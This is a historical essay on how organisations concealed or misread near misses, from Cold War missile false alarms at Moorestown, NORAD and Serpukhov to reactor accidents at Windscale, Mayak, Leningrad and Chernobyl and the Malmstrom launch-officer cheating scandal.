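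Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, someone at Moorestown was running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The operators confused the two and told NORAD by telephone that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. NORAD alerted its whole command. The time passed without an explosion, and Moorestown then explained the mistake. Alan Phillips, whose account for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation mostly follows Sagan's book, adds that the other radars, which should have contradicted the warning, were not working. Moorestown had no notice of the satellite because the facility that normally sent such notices had other duties during the crisis. That afternoon the radar at Laredo, Texas, mistook another satellite for two missiles over Georgia.

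The official reports written after the operation recorded no serious false warnings, and even recommended setting up the same radars again in any future crisis. Sagan read the log books and unit histories, interviewed participants, and counted at least three false warnings. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) reproduces the passages in which he describes them.

The earliest of these false warnings came on 26 October, when Moorestown's operators saw a missile that turned out to be an American test launch from Florida, which nobody had told them about. The Air Defense Command sent a colonel to Florida at once to arrange advance notice of launches, and there seem to have been no more alarms of that kind. So the people running the radars could learn from a false warning within days, although their successors would find no mention of one in the official reports.

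It is unclear why the reports left the alarms out. Phillips thinks many false alarms stay unknown because people want to avoid blame and protect their unit's reputation. But whoever wrote the reports may have thought that a mistake corrected within minutes was not serious.

### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

Seventeen years later, on the morning of 9 November 1979, test data again appeared as an attack. Screens at the four command posts showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president was to command a nuclear war took off without him. Unlike the Moorestown operators, the officers could check other sensors. The satellites and radars had detected no missiles, and the threat assessment conference ended within six minutes.

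Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that a NORAD employee had loaded an exercise tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with a commentary, calls this a distortion. Staff had been testing NORAD's main computer system, 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure. In March 1980 its commander, General James Hartinger, told the head of the Air Force that he was still not sure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. The simpler story persisted, and forty years later UPI (2019) described the alarm as the result of "a nearly catastrophic blunder" at NORAD.

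It is unclear whether anyone at NORAD in 1979 remembered Moorestown. An officer who looked for it in the official reports would have found nothing, and would have had little reason to search the old log books. According to the Archive, the false warnings of the Cuban crisis were almost unknown for many years.

But NORAD's officials knew, even without the example of Moorestown, that testing software on a live warning system was risky. When Senator Gary Hart visited in December 1979 and asked why they had allowed it, they told him they had recommended a separate computer for testing, but the request had been turned down for "lack of funds". A record of an earlier alarm with a similar cause might have strengthened their case for the money.

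The defence secretary, Harold Brown, sent President Carter a detailed explanation of the November alarm. In a covering note titled *NORAD False Alarm*, Brzezinski, the national security adviser, summarised Brown as concluding that "the system has been vindicated" because it had contained and corrected the errors. In Dillon and Tinsley's terms, this was a "resilient" reading of a near miss. It was partly justified, because the officers had checked the sensors and stopped. But someone who reads the event that way will see less urgency in keeping test data out of the live system.

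Simulated data got into the warning system again four months later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes a test on 5 March at a new West Coast radar that was not yet in service. The system treated one simulated target as real, and NORAD held a missile display conference. The matter went no further, but the Joint Chiefs still reported it to Brown, which suggests that senior officers were readier to report minor mistakes after November.

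### The Soviet complaint and the American reply

The Soviet government also had reason to want an explanation, because its officers might have seen American aircraft taking off. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's leaders during the alarm.

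The Defense Department and Brzezinski took charge of the reply. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the proposed wording was insulting and the Soviet concern was reasonable. He wrote to Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me". His memo may never have reached Vance, since someone drew a line through it. Vance then approved the harsher draft by accident and did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December an American official delivered the reply, which called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and said that American forces were under "reliable control". The Soviets answered that they had raised a "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted an argument.

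American officials had a diplomatic reason to be defensive, because their European allies were deciding whether to accept new American nuclear missiles and Moscow could have used the alarm to cast doubt on American control of such weapons. On 28 November the State Department briefed the allies in secret. It correctly told them that part of a test tape had entered the system and that no operator had made a mistake, but it wrongly said the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. The allies were given a more accurate account of the cause than the American public.

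Doubts within the White House were stronger. On 3 October, five weeks before the November alarm, a West Coast radar had mistaken a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. William Odom, an officer on the national security staff, was on the 4 a.m. conference call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), he told Brzezinski that under the rules the duty officer should also have brought in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and that the duty staff had considered doing so. That autumn Odom also argued against a new option in the war plan to launch missiles as soon as sensors reported an attack, writing in a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019) that the warning systems were "just not good enough".

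### The 46-cent chip, June 1980

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. NORAD told SAC by telephone that it had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union, and later the Pentagon's screen showed missiles from submarines.

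Within minutes the officers concluded that the warnings were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer still escalated to a threat assessment conference. Hart and his fellow senator Barry Goldwater accepted that he did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But this was an odd choice, because such a conference automatically starts new precautions. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

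A well-known series of telephone calls probably also took place that night. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, rang back to say 2,200, and then called a third time to say it was a false alarm, a minute before Brzezinski would have telephoned the president. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the details may not be exact. Newly declassified papers point to 3 June, though Gates thought exercise tapes were the cause and the Archive in 2012 dated the calls to November 1979. The Arms Control Association revised an essay in 2020 to take the papers into account.

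NORAD's engineers tried to find the fault by running the computers in the same configuration as on 3 June. On 6 June the false warnings came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

The investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that the lines were open. Each had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was randomly changing some zeros to 2s, so "000" might become "002" or "200". NORAD's own officers could not see this because they had no display of the outgoing messages, and no program compared those messages with the sensor data.

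An earlier false warning occurred on 28 May, when screens at two command posts showed thousands of missiles for a few seconds. Officers did not call a conference, but NORAD began looking for the fault. The event remained unknown outside the government until 2012, when the Archive published a heavily censored memo from Brown to Carter.

On 12 July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been "unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests". Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The contractor that examined the chip still concluded that it was the cause. It very likely was, but the diagnosis was less certain than newspaper headlines made it sound.

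### What the inquiries counted

Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee and published their report in October 1980. They gave these figures for missile display conferences:

| Period | Routine conferences | Conferences about a possible threat to North America |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

Officers were thus holding about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Nearly all were normal for a system that must be sensitive enough not to miss a launch. Satellites also detect heat from sources other than missiles, and officers once mistook a fire at a broken gas pipeline for an attempt to blind a satellite with a laser. This practice probably helped officers recognise the false warnings of June, but it may also have produced some of the complacency that Shulman complained about.

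The number of false warnings caused by faulty equipment is much less certain. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of occasions when a computer or communications device generated false data, so engineers looking for a pattern would have had to rely on memory. NORAD's spokesmen thought such errors happened two or three times a year. If they were right, there would have been 16 to 24 between 1972, when NORAD began linking its warning systems, and 1980.

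Sources disagree even on the number of threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. The senators listed four: the October radar error, the November exercise data, a Soviet training launch in March 1980, and the alarm of 3 June. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted five by including the alarm of 6 June. The senators were probably right, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written on 6 June, describes that day's alarm as contained below the level of a threat assessment conference.

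The two inquiries also differed in tone. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had recognised the errors and prevented any irrevocable action. They thought SAC had been prudent to start its engines, and mainly criticised divided management and slow rules for buying computers. GAO's auditors were harsher in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), judging that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis" and that the alarms of November and June had been preventable.

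GAO found no evidence that the purchasing rules were to blame. It attributed the system's wider problems to poor management and to a 1970 decision by the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs to make NORAD use the military's standard computers. These were not powerful enough, so NORAD had to postpone 49 planned functions of the warning system. GAO had reported on the problems in 1978, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the exercise data appeared on its screens.

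### Did blaming a chip protect the system?

Sagan thinks that defence officials were reluctant to admit failings in their organisation and preferred to blame a cheap chip or an employee who had inserted the wrong tape. They could replace the chip or retrain the employee without asking why NORAD tested software on live computers or why one faulty component could create the appearance of an attack. He thinks they had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof".

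Officials' public statements fit this reading fairly well. The wrong-tape story was misleading and left out the request for a separate test computer. In June, Brown advised Carter to stress that "human safeguards" left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", though he had privately told the president that he considered the situation "very serious". But in explaining the June alarms, the Pentagon mentioned "faulty message design" as well as the chip.

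The repairs fit Sagan's reading less well, because they went far beyond replacing a part. The engineers clearly understood that the design was at fault, whatever officials told the newspapers. NORAD stopped using the attack-warning format for its line checks, gave its officers a display of outgoing messages, and added programs to check them for errors. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. The government also built the separate test centre for $16 million. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two, and the centre began work on 29 September 1980.

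However, they had understood part of this before November 1979 and had not received the money. The alarm or the publicity may have changed minds, but their effects are hard to separate because the story leaked so quickly.

Progress was slower on the problems that GAO had traced to senior commanders. In 1981 NORAD still had no exemption from the rule about standard computers. In 1985 GAO told Congress that false events were continuing and that modern equipment, once due in 1988, would not be ready before 1992. Congress had recommended quarterly reports on the modernisation, but GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them. Sagan's explanation seems strongest here, because NORAD's engineers could change the format of a message without embarrassing senior officers, but replacing the computers meant admitting that the Joint Chiefs had chosen the wrong ones.

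The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* takes a more favourable view of the system, attributing the harmless outcome of these alarms mostly to very conservative engineering. The November and June warnings support this view, since independent sensors let officers reject them within minutes. Sagan replies that the timing was fortunate, because officers might have been less calm during a crisis or if a real Soviet missile test had coincided with the false data. Such a coincidence was plausible, since in March 1980 a Soviet training launch had by itself caused a threat assessment conference when one missile's path seemed to lead towards the United States.

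### Petrov, September 1983

After the June alarms, journalists asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw American forces go on alert and reacted. An unnamed American defence official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he could not be certain. He later explained, in remarks quoted in O'Reilly's *Geekonomics*, that "missile attacks do not start from just one base" and that a computer is "by definition, brainless". Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of missile engines.

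By Petrov's own account, his superiors first praised him and promised a reward, then reprimanded him for not recording the alarm in the duty log as it happened. He received no reward, moved to a less sensitive post and retired early, although he said that nobody had forced him out. He believed that rewarding him would have embarrassed the influential scientists and officers responsible for the satellites. They would have had to admit that their new system had reported an attack that did not exist, and someone would then have had to answer for it. This explanation rests largely on his word, but it is plausible. Like the American officials who blamed a chip, his superiors could avoid awkward questions about the system's design by focusing on a minor fault, the incomplete log.

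The Soviet Union also had a sound military reason for silence, since publicity would have revealed a weakness in its satellites to the United States. The public learned of the alarm only in the 1990s, when Yury Votintsev, a retired general who had received Petrov's report, described it.

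## Reactor accidents kept secret in Britain and the Soviet Union, 1957 to 1986

Countries make plutonium for bombs in reactors and extract it in chemical plants, and both can have accidents. Two of the worst happened within a fortnight in 1957. On 29 September a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium works in the southern Urals. On 10 October staff at Windscale, its counterpart on the coast of north-west England, found one of their reactors on fire.

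The reactors at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine also came out of the weapons programme. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which oversaw their design, ran the Soviet nuclear weapons industry. The main source on the 1986 accident is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their earlier findings and reprinted two Soviet investigations. According to one of these, the committee that supervised the safety of nuclear power was a division of the same ministry until 1984.

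### Windscale, October 1957

Windscale's two reactors, known as piles, were stacks of graphite cooled by air. Neutrons from the uranium fuel knocked atoms in the graphite out of place, which stored energy that could later escape as sudden heat, so the staff released it from time to time by gently warming the pile. In October 1957 the first warming seemed to be dying away, so they warmed the pile again, and it caught fire.

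At the inquiry, a witness quoted by Daxue Sun defended the second heating: "We've done this reheating several times before with no serious ill effects." He had taken the earlier good outcomes as proof that the method was safe, as NASA's engineers later did with foam strikes on the shuttle.

An MP asked for an independent inquiry, but the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, had already appointed its own with Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's approval. The inquiry's chairman, Sir William Penney, directed Britain's atomic weapons laboratory and was a full member of the Authority, according to The National Archives. Even so, his committee was candid. It questioned 37 people and reported on 26 October that the staff had applied the second heating too soon and too quickly, that the instruments were inadequate, and that the Authority had organised the work badly.

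The report came just after Macmillan had returned from Washington, where President Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to relax a law that had severely restricted the sharing of nuclear weapon secrets since 1946. "How are we to deal with Sir William Penney's report," Macmillan wrote. He feared that the accident would harm nuclear relations with the United States, according to Wikipedia's *Windscale fire*.

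On 8 November 1957, Macmillan told the House of Commons that he wanted to give it "the fullest possible information" and offered a White Paper containing "a less technical version" of the report by Penney's committee (Hansard, 1957). He did not mention that he had ordered the report rewritten after members of the Atomic Energy Authority expressed concern about its findings. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, based on files released in January 1988, reports that he told the Cabinet that publishing the original would not be in the public interest, and that officials tried to recall every copy.

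Yet British officials gave information from the original report to American atomic energy officials. Macmillan was presumably more worried about Congress and the newspapers than about American experts. Congress changed the law in 1958, but no one can know whether a frank report would have stopped it.

There was also a military reason for some secrecy. Sun writes that the report revealed how producing material for a megaton bomb had contributed to the fire. But the government could have removed such passages and published the rest.

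When the files came out, a minister told Parliament that everything in them about the causes and effects of the fire was already public (Hansard, 1988). This is weak evidence about what people could have known in 1957, because researchers had had thirty years to fill the gaps. Still, the secrecy probably did little to stop the Authority from learning the engineering lessons. Its senior people had read the full report, and they never restarted either pile. The secrecy did more harm to the public, because people living near Windscale could not judge how well the Authority was running it.

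### Mayak, September 1957

In *The Kyshtym Explosion*, the historian Kate Brown describes the closed city beside the Mayak plant as a comfortable place with good wages and schools, whose workers signed oaths of secrecy. The plant stored liquid waste from plutonium production in underground steel tanks. The tanks had cooling equipment because radioactive decay heats such waste, according to William Robert Johnston in *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957*. When the cooling failed on one tank, the waste dried out and its nitrate salts exploded. The explosion was chemical, but it spread radioactive material over 20,000 square kilometres where 270,000 people lived, according to Rabl (2012) in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*.

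The authorities did not at first tell people nearby what had happened, though they evacuated about 10,000 of them over time. Sky History attributes the silence partly to the secrecy of Mayak and partly to the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which brought the Soviet Union great prestige that October. The secrecy put residents at risk because they did not know to avoid milk and crops from contaminated land. The Soviet government kept the accident almost completely secret until 1989.

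Outside the Soviet Union, the public first heard of the explosion in 1976 from Zhores Medvedev, an émigré scientist. American intelligence had known about it much earlier. In 1978 a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked about the rumoured accident, and the staff attached several CIA reports to their written reply. One, from May 1958, relayed what Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world fair were saying about the accident, according to The Black Vault.

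Rabl argues that informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture by 1960. He thinks officials kept quiet to protect the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium works in Washington State. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*, a CIA memo on the released reports, describes most of them as exaggerated or hearsay and says Medvedev also exaggerated greatly. The CIA's picture may therefore have been less clear than Rabl believes, although the agency might have written the same memo if it wanted to play down the accident.

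The CIA also kept silent for an ordinary reason, to protect its informants and hide what its spy planes could see. But Hanford's engineers kept hot radioactive waste in underground tanks too, and they needed to know that such a tank could explode. It is unclear whether anyone with access to the intelligence told them.

### How the Chernobyl type of reactor could run away

The Soviet Union built the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, in large numbers from the 1970s. Like any reactor, it runs at steady power when each atom that splits causes, on average, exactly one more to split. Engineers call any departure from this balance "reactivity". Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Control rods absorb neutrons, the particles that split the atoms, so pushing the rods into the core normally lowers reactivity.

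In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting atoms. Water runs through tubes in the graphite to carry away the heat, and it also absorbs some neutrons. When the water boils, less of it is left in the tubes to absorb neutrons, so the power can rise and boil still more water. In most Western reactors, water both carries away the heat and slows the neutrons, so losing water weakens the reaction.

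The designers had calculated that an RBMK would shut itself down if its core lost all its water. Calculations made from 1980 onwards showed that reactivity would instead rise by about 5β, where β is the share of neutrons, under 1 per cent, that emerge seconds after an atom splits rather than at once. These late neutrons slow the reaction enough for people and machines to control it. When reactivity exceeds 1β, the reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

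This feedback was worst when few control rods were in the core. Operators tracked the "reactivity margin", which is roughly the amount of absorption still in the core, measured in control rods. At Chernobyl they needed the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26 rods, and had to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15.

### Leningrad, November 1975

The first large RBMK stood near Leningrad. On the night of 30 November 1975, its crew were taking one of its two turbines offline for repairs when an operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct this mistake from plant workers' memoirs. The crew then restarted the reactor with a margin far below 15 rods. A fuel channel broke, and radioactive material escaped.

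Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel. The weapons ministry's experts evidently suspected something worse, because in 1976 a commission it had set up called for urgent work on what happened when steam replaced water in the core. The Kurchatov Institute, the scientific manager of the RBMK, also wanted a faster emergency shutdown system. A Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, concluded that these experts had understood the design was at fault. But the people running other RBMKs did not hear the real causes.

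Soviet engineers did switch to richer fuel and add automatic controls to make the reactor more stable. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer in 1986, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the limits of 26 and 15 rods also dated from the Leningrad accident. But the plants received these limits without the full reason for them. Their staff thought the margin mattered because it helped them keep the power even across the core.

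Yusov and colleagues mention that Vitaly Borets, an engineer from Chernobyl, was training at Leningrad at the time of the accident but did not see it. He may have brought some news of it home. Even so, the IAEA's advisers found that Chernobyl's operating staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident.

The Leningrad accident was a milder precursor of Chernobyl, in that both reactors became unstable with few control rods in the core. It is less clear whether the Leningrad accident also involved the control rod fault that engineers measured eight years later.

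### The fault in the control rods, 1983 to 1984

A piece of graphite 4.5 metres long hung below the absorbing part of each RBMK control rod. It was meant to keep water out of the channel when the operator raised the rod, because water would have absorbed neutrons and wasted fuel. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre-high core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it.

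When an operator ordered a shutdown, the rod moved down and its graphite section pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose in the lower part of the core before the absorbing part of the rod arrived there. The rod moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to displace the water, and the rod took 18 seconds to go in completely. The effect was small if only a few rods started from the top, but if nearly all of them did, the emergency shutdown could begin by increasing the power.

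Engineers measured this effect late in 1983 while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and also found it at the new fourth reactor at Chernobyl, which later exploded. In December the Kurchatov Institute drew attention to the danger and wrote that further analysis would probably reveal "other dangerous situations".

On 2 February 1984 the institute that had designed the reactor sent a more reassuring letter, which Forgotten Chernobyl has published in translation. Its deputy head, Yuri Cherkashov, called the effect "a known phenomenon" and said that engineers had never observed it when they dropped all the rods together, because some rods were always partway into the core already. He suggested changing the rods in the longer term and immediately limiting operators to withdrawing 150 of the 211 rods completely.

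The mailing list for the warning letter included the directors of the Kursk, Smolensk, Ignalina and Chernobyl power stations. Viktor Brukhanov was Chernobyl's director, but there is no sign that the warning reached the plant's control room. Even this letter identified the institutes only by numbered post boxes, the usual Soviet way of hiding who did secret work.

Nobody added the 150-rod limit to the operating instructions, and the IAEA advisers write that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many engineers seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The limit would also have been a poor safeguard, because Shteynberg's commission calculated that operators could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods.

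### The night of 26 April 1986

Chernobyl's staff planned to test a safety feature while shutting down the fourth reactor for maintenance. If the station lost outside power, its emergency diesel generators would take time to start, and the staff wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could keep the water pumps running until they did. They had tried this on another reactor in 1982, without success, and again in 1984 and 1985.

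On 25 April the Chernobyl operators had already halved the reactor's power for a planned test when the regional grid controller asked them to keep supplying electricity. This delayed the test by about nine hours. After a reactor's power falls, xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel, and operators have to pull out control rods to compensate. Shortly after midnight the power unexpectedly dropped almost to zero. The operators withdrew more rods and raised it to 200 megawatts, then went ahead with the test, although the test programme called for 700.

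By that time the reactivity margin was only about eight rods. The crew probably did not know this. The control room had no gauge for it, and the computer took several minutes to calculate it and was unreliable that night. Investigators later worked out the figure from a magnetic tape.

Calculations made after the accident show that an emergency shutdown would quickly have cut the reaction with a margin of about 30 rods' worth of absorption in the core. With 15, it would have had little effect for the first six seconds, and with seven, it would have increased reactivity for the first eight.

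The test began at 1:23:04, and the instrument readings were steady for more than half a minute. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Dyatlov, who was in the room, recalled that nobody seemed alarmed and that the crew had agreed beforehand to press it as part of the test. Shteynberg's commission could not establish why the operator pressed it. Three seconds later, alarms signalled a surge in power, and within a few more seconds explosions destroyed the reactor.

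The graphite in the rods probably started the surge or greatly worsened it, and the steam then drove it out of control. The IAEA advisers say only that the rods' contribution was "probably" decisive, because the surviving data do not rule out every other trigger.

### How investigators came to blame the operators

In August 1986 Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the Chernobyl accident was caused by "an extremely improbable combination of violations" of the rules by the staff. They did not disclose the fault in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible and relied on it in their *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986).

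Soviet officials had already received a better explanation. On 1 May, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the design of the core and the rods had caused it. He soon wrote to the country's leaders too. By the end of the month, experts at the power ministry had also pointed to the rods. But in June a scientific council chaired by Aleksandrov blamed the accident on staff errors alone. His institute had managed the science behind the reactor, so he had an interest in blaming the staff.

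Foreign analysts helped to uncover the fault. When they tried to reproduce the surge from the data presented in Vienna, some found that steam alone did not account for it and suggested that the control rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged this effect in 1987.

In INSAG-7, the advisers withdrew or weakened several of their charges against the operators:

| The charge in 1986 | The finding in 1992 |
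|---|---|
| They broke a rule against running below 700 megawatts | There was no such rule, though there should have been |
| They wrongly switched off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked a signal that would have saved the reactor by shutting it down | The procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
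| They ran the reactor with too small a reactivity margin | They did, but nobody had told them its full importance for safety |

The advisers still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one planned. Dyatlov, who had drawn up the test programme and spent almost four years in prison, insisted that the design was the sole cause. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but experts from the designers' own institutes partly supported his view. In the other Soviet investigation that the IAEA reprinted, they listed among the RBMK's drawbacks that its shutdown was slow and could initially increase reactivity.

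### Would openness have prevented Chernobyl?

The best argument that disclosure would have prevented the Chernobyl accident is that the flaw could be partly fixed at low cost, without replacing the reactors. Within six weeks of the accident, Soviet engineers had announced plans to stop the control rods from rising all the way out of the core and to raise the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30. If the operators had known in 1984 that their emergency shutdown could raise the power, they would have had a strong reason to demand such changes, and to abandon the test when the power collapsed.

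But the people who could order repairs already knew of the fault, so ignorance doesn't explain why they did so little. Economic pressures explain some of it. Planners had chosen the RBMK for Chernobyl because its equipment was easier to obtain, even though it had the worst technical and economic figures of the three options. The designers accepted stronger steam feedback to get more energy from the fuel. They also designed the emergency system to lower the power gradually in most accidents instead of stopping the reactor, because the electricity grid depended on it. Power stations rewarded staff for meeting production targets, which encouraged them to keep operating when something went wrong.

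Modifications might have been slow even without secrecy. Shteynberg's commission complained in 1991 that the weapons ministry's 1976 recommendations had still not been carried out. Publishing lessons is also not enough to make people learn from them. American investigators had published the lessons of Three Mile Island, but the head of the IAEA pointed out that the Soviet Union had not acted on them.

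The operators' breaches of procedure are a weaker explanation. The operators did break the rule about the margin, and a crew that ignores one rule may ignore another. But they thought they were risking an uneven distribution of power, and people usually take more care if they know the risk is an explosion. Following the rule could also cause the accident if operators noticed late that the margin had fallen to 15 rods, because it required them to shut the reactor down at once. Shteynberg's commission described how a reactor could have reached much the same state after an automatic cut in power, without any mistake by the crew.

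A full explanation to the operators would probably have prevented the explosion that night, but the reactor would still have been unsafe, because a burst pipe or a failed pump could also have set off the steam feedback.

The 1984 letter shows why sharing the measurements alone was not enough. The largest effect Cherkashov reported was 0.03β, which looked harmless. According to Dyatlov, later calculations put the effect on the night of the accident at about 1β, some thirty times as much, because far more rods moved at once and the power was unevenly spread through the core. The designers had not worked out how large the effect could become. Independent reviewers with access to the design might have made them do so, and the IAEA's advisers thought such a review would "surely" have exposed the defects. But reviewers in 1984 would have had to find the danger without an explosion to explain, unlike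 the foreign analysts who suspected the rods in 1986.

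## Mishaps and inspections in the US Air Force's nuclear units, 2007 to 2017

When the Cold War ended, the US Air Force lost much of its interest in nuclear weapons. It disbanded Strategic Air Command in 1992 and put the missile force under a command that specialised in conventional air power, then under one that specialised in space. According to *A year later* (Lowther, 2015), ambitious officers used to say "If you're not in space, you're not in the race". Lowther, who served on an Air Force team that investigated the missile units, thinks mistakes and deliberate rule-breaking became more common as staff came to see their work as a dead end.

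### Minot and Barksdale, August 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that ground staff had loaded by mistake. For 36 hours the Air Force did not know where the warheads were, according to *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016). Arms Control Wonk's *Minot AFB Investigation, meet FOIA* traces the mistake to a change in the schedule of missiles to be moved that did not reach everyone. Its author waited two years for a censored copy of the Air Force's investigation.

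CNN reported the flight within about a week. The Air Force normally refuses to confirm or deny that nuclear weapons were involved in an incident, but in October its civilian head, Michael Wynne, made "a one-time exception" to "restore confidence", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He also said there had never been "an unsafe condition". He may have been right that the warheads could not have exploded, but the Air Force could hardly have been guarding them properly when it did not know where they were.

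In March 2008 the Air Force discovered that it had mistakenly sent nuclear missile components to Taiwan 18 months earlier. That June the defence secretary, Robert Gates, removed the Air Force secretary, Michael Wynne, and the service's top general. He also asked James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, to lead a task force on the management of nuclear weapons. In September the task force reported that the Air Force had given its nuclear mission lower priority as conventional needs became more pressing, according to the Arms Control Association. Its final report, in January 2009, found a "distressing degree of inattention" among senior officials across the Defense Department, though it thought the Navy had looked after its weapons credibly, according to Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009).

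These findings point to neglect more than concealment. The Air Force responded in 2009 by putting its nuclear bombers and missiles under a new Global Strike Command. It also inspected its nuclear units much more often. In 2013 the missile wing at Minot spent more than 100 days on 32 inspections and practice inspections. The extra scrutiny corrected some of the neglect but also gave people more reason to hide mistakes.

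### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

The Air Force keeps its long-range nuclear missile, the Minuteman III, in underground silos on the northern plains. The young officers who would launch it work 24-hour shifts in underground control centres. Each month they took three tests of about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but their commanders wanted 100, and in some cases the scores alone determined who was promoted, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Promotion to instructor cut an officer's underground shifts from eight a month to two.

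An honest officer was unlikely to keep up perfect scores for long. Someone with a 99% chance of answering each question correctly would have got all 90 of a month's questions right in only about two months out of five (0.99^90 ≈ 0.40).

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which has 150 of the missiles, had been cheating on tests. Investigators looking into drug use had found test answers on officers' phones. Four officers were at the centre of a group that shared answers by text message, and the evidence covered November 2011 to November 2013. The inquiry eventually covered 100 officers, in a wing with roughly 200 launch officers. It cleared nine, and the other 91 had either cheated or known about the cheating and kept quiet. The Air Force removed nine of the wing's leaders, and the wing's commander resigned.

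None of the officers had needed the answers to pass. Stephen Wilson, the general in charge of Global Strike Command, blamed a "marked fear of failure, which kept Airmen from identifying their weaknesses". Tests are supposed to show commanders what their crews do not know. When nearly everyone in a wing scored 100 per cent, the wing looked excellent, but its commanders learned almost nothing from the scores about where crews needed more training.

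It is less clear how much the commanders knew. Lieutenant General James Holmes, who led the investigation, concluded that none of them had taken part or known about the specific methods of cheating. But he found that leaders had pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for officers who might fall short, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Report links Air Force cheating to flawed leadership* (2014). In his report, 60 per cent of crew members said their squadron leaders knew about the sharing of answers, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*. One said that "leadership pretends that the cheating is not happening".

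Junior officers' beliefs about their superiors are weak evidence of what the superiors knew. But those beliefs help explain why nobody reported the cheating, a silence the departing wing commander complained about bitterly. An officer who thinks the boss already knows will expect a report to achieve nothing except trouble for himself and his friends.

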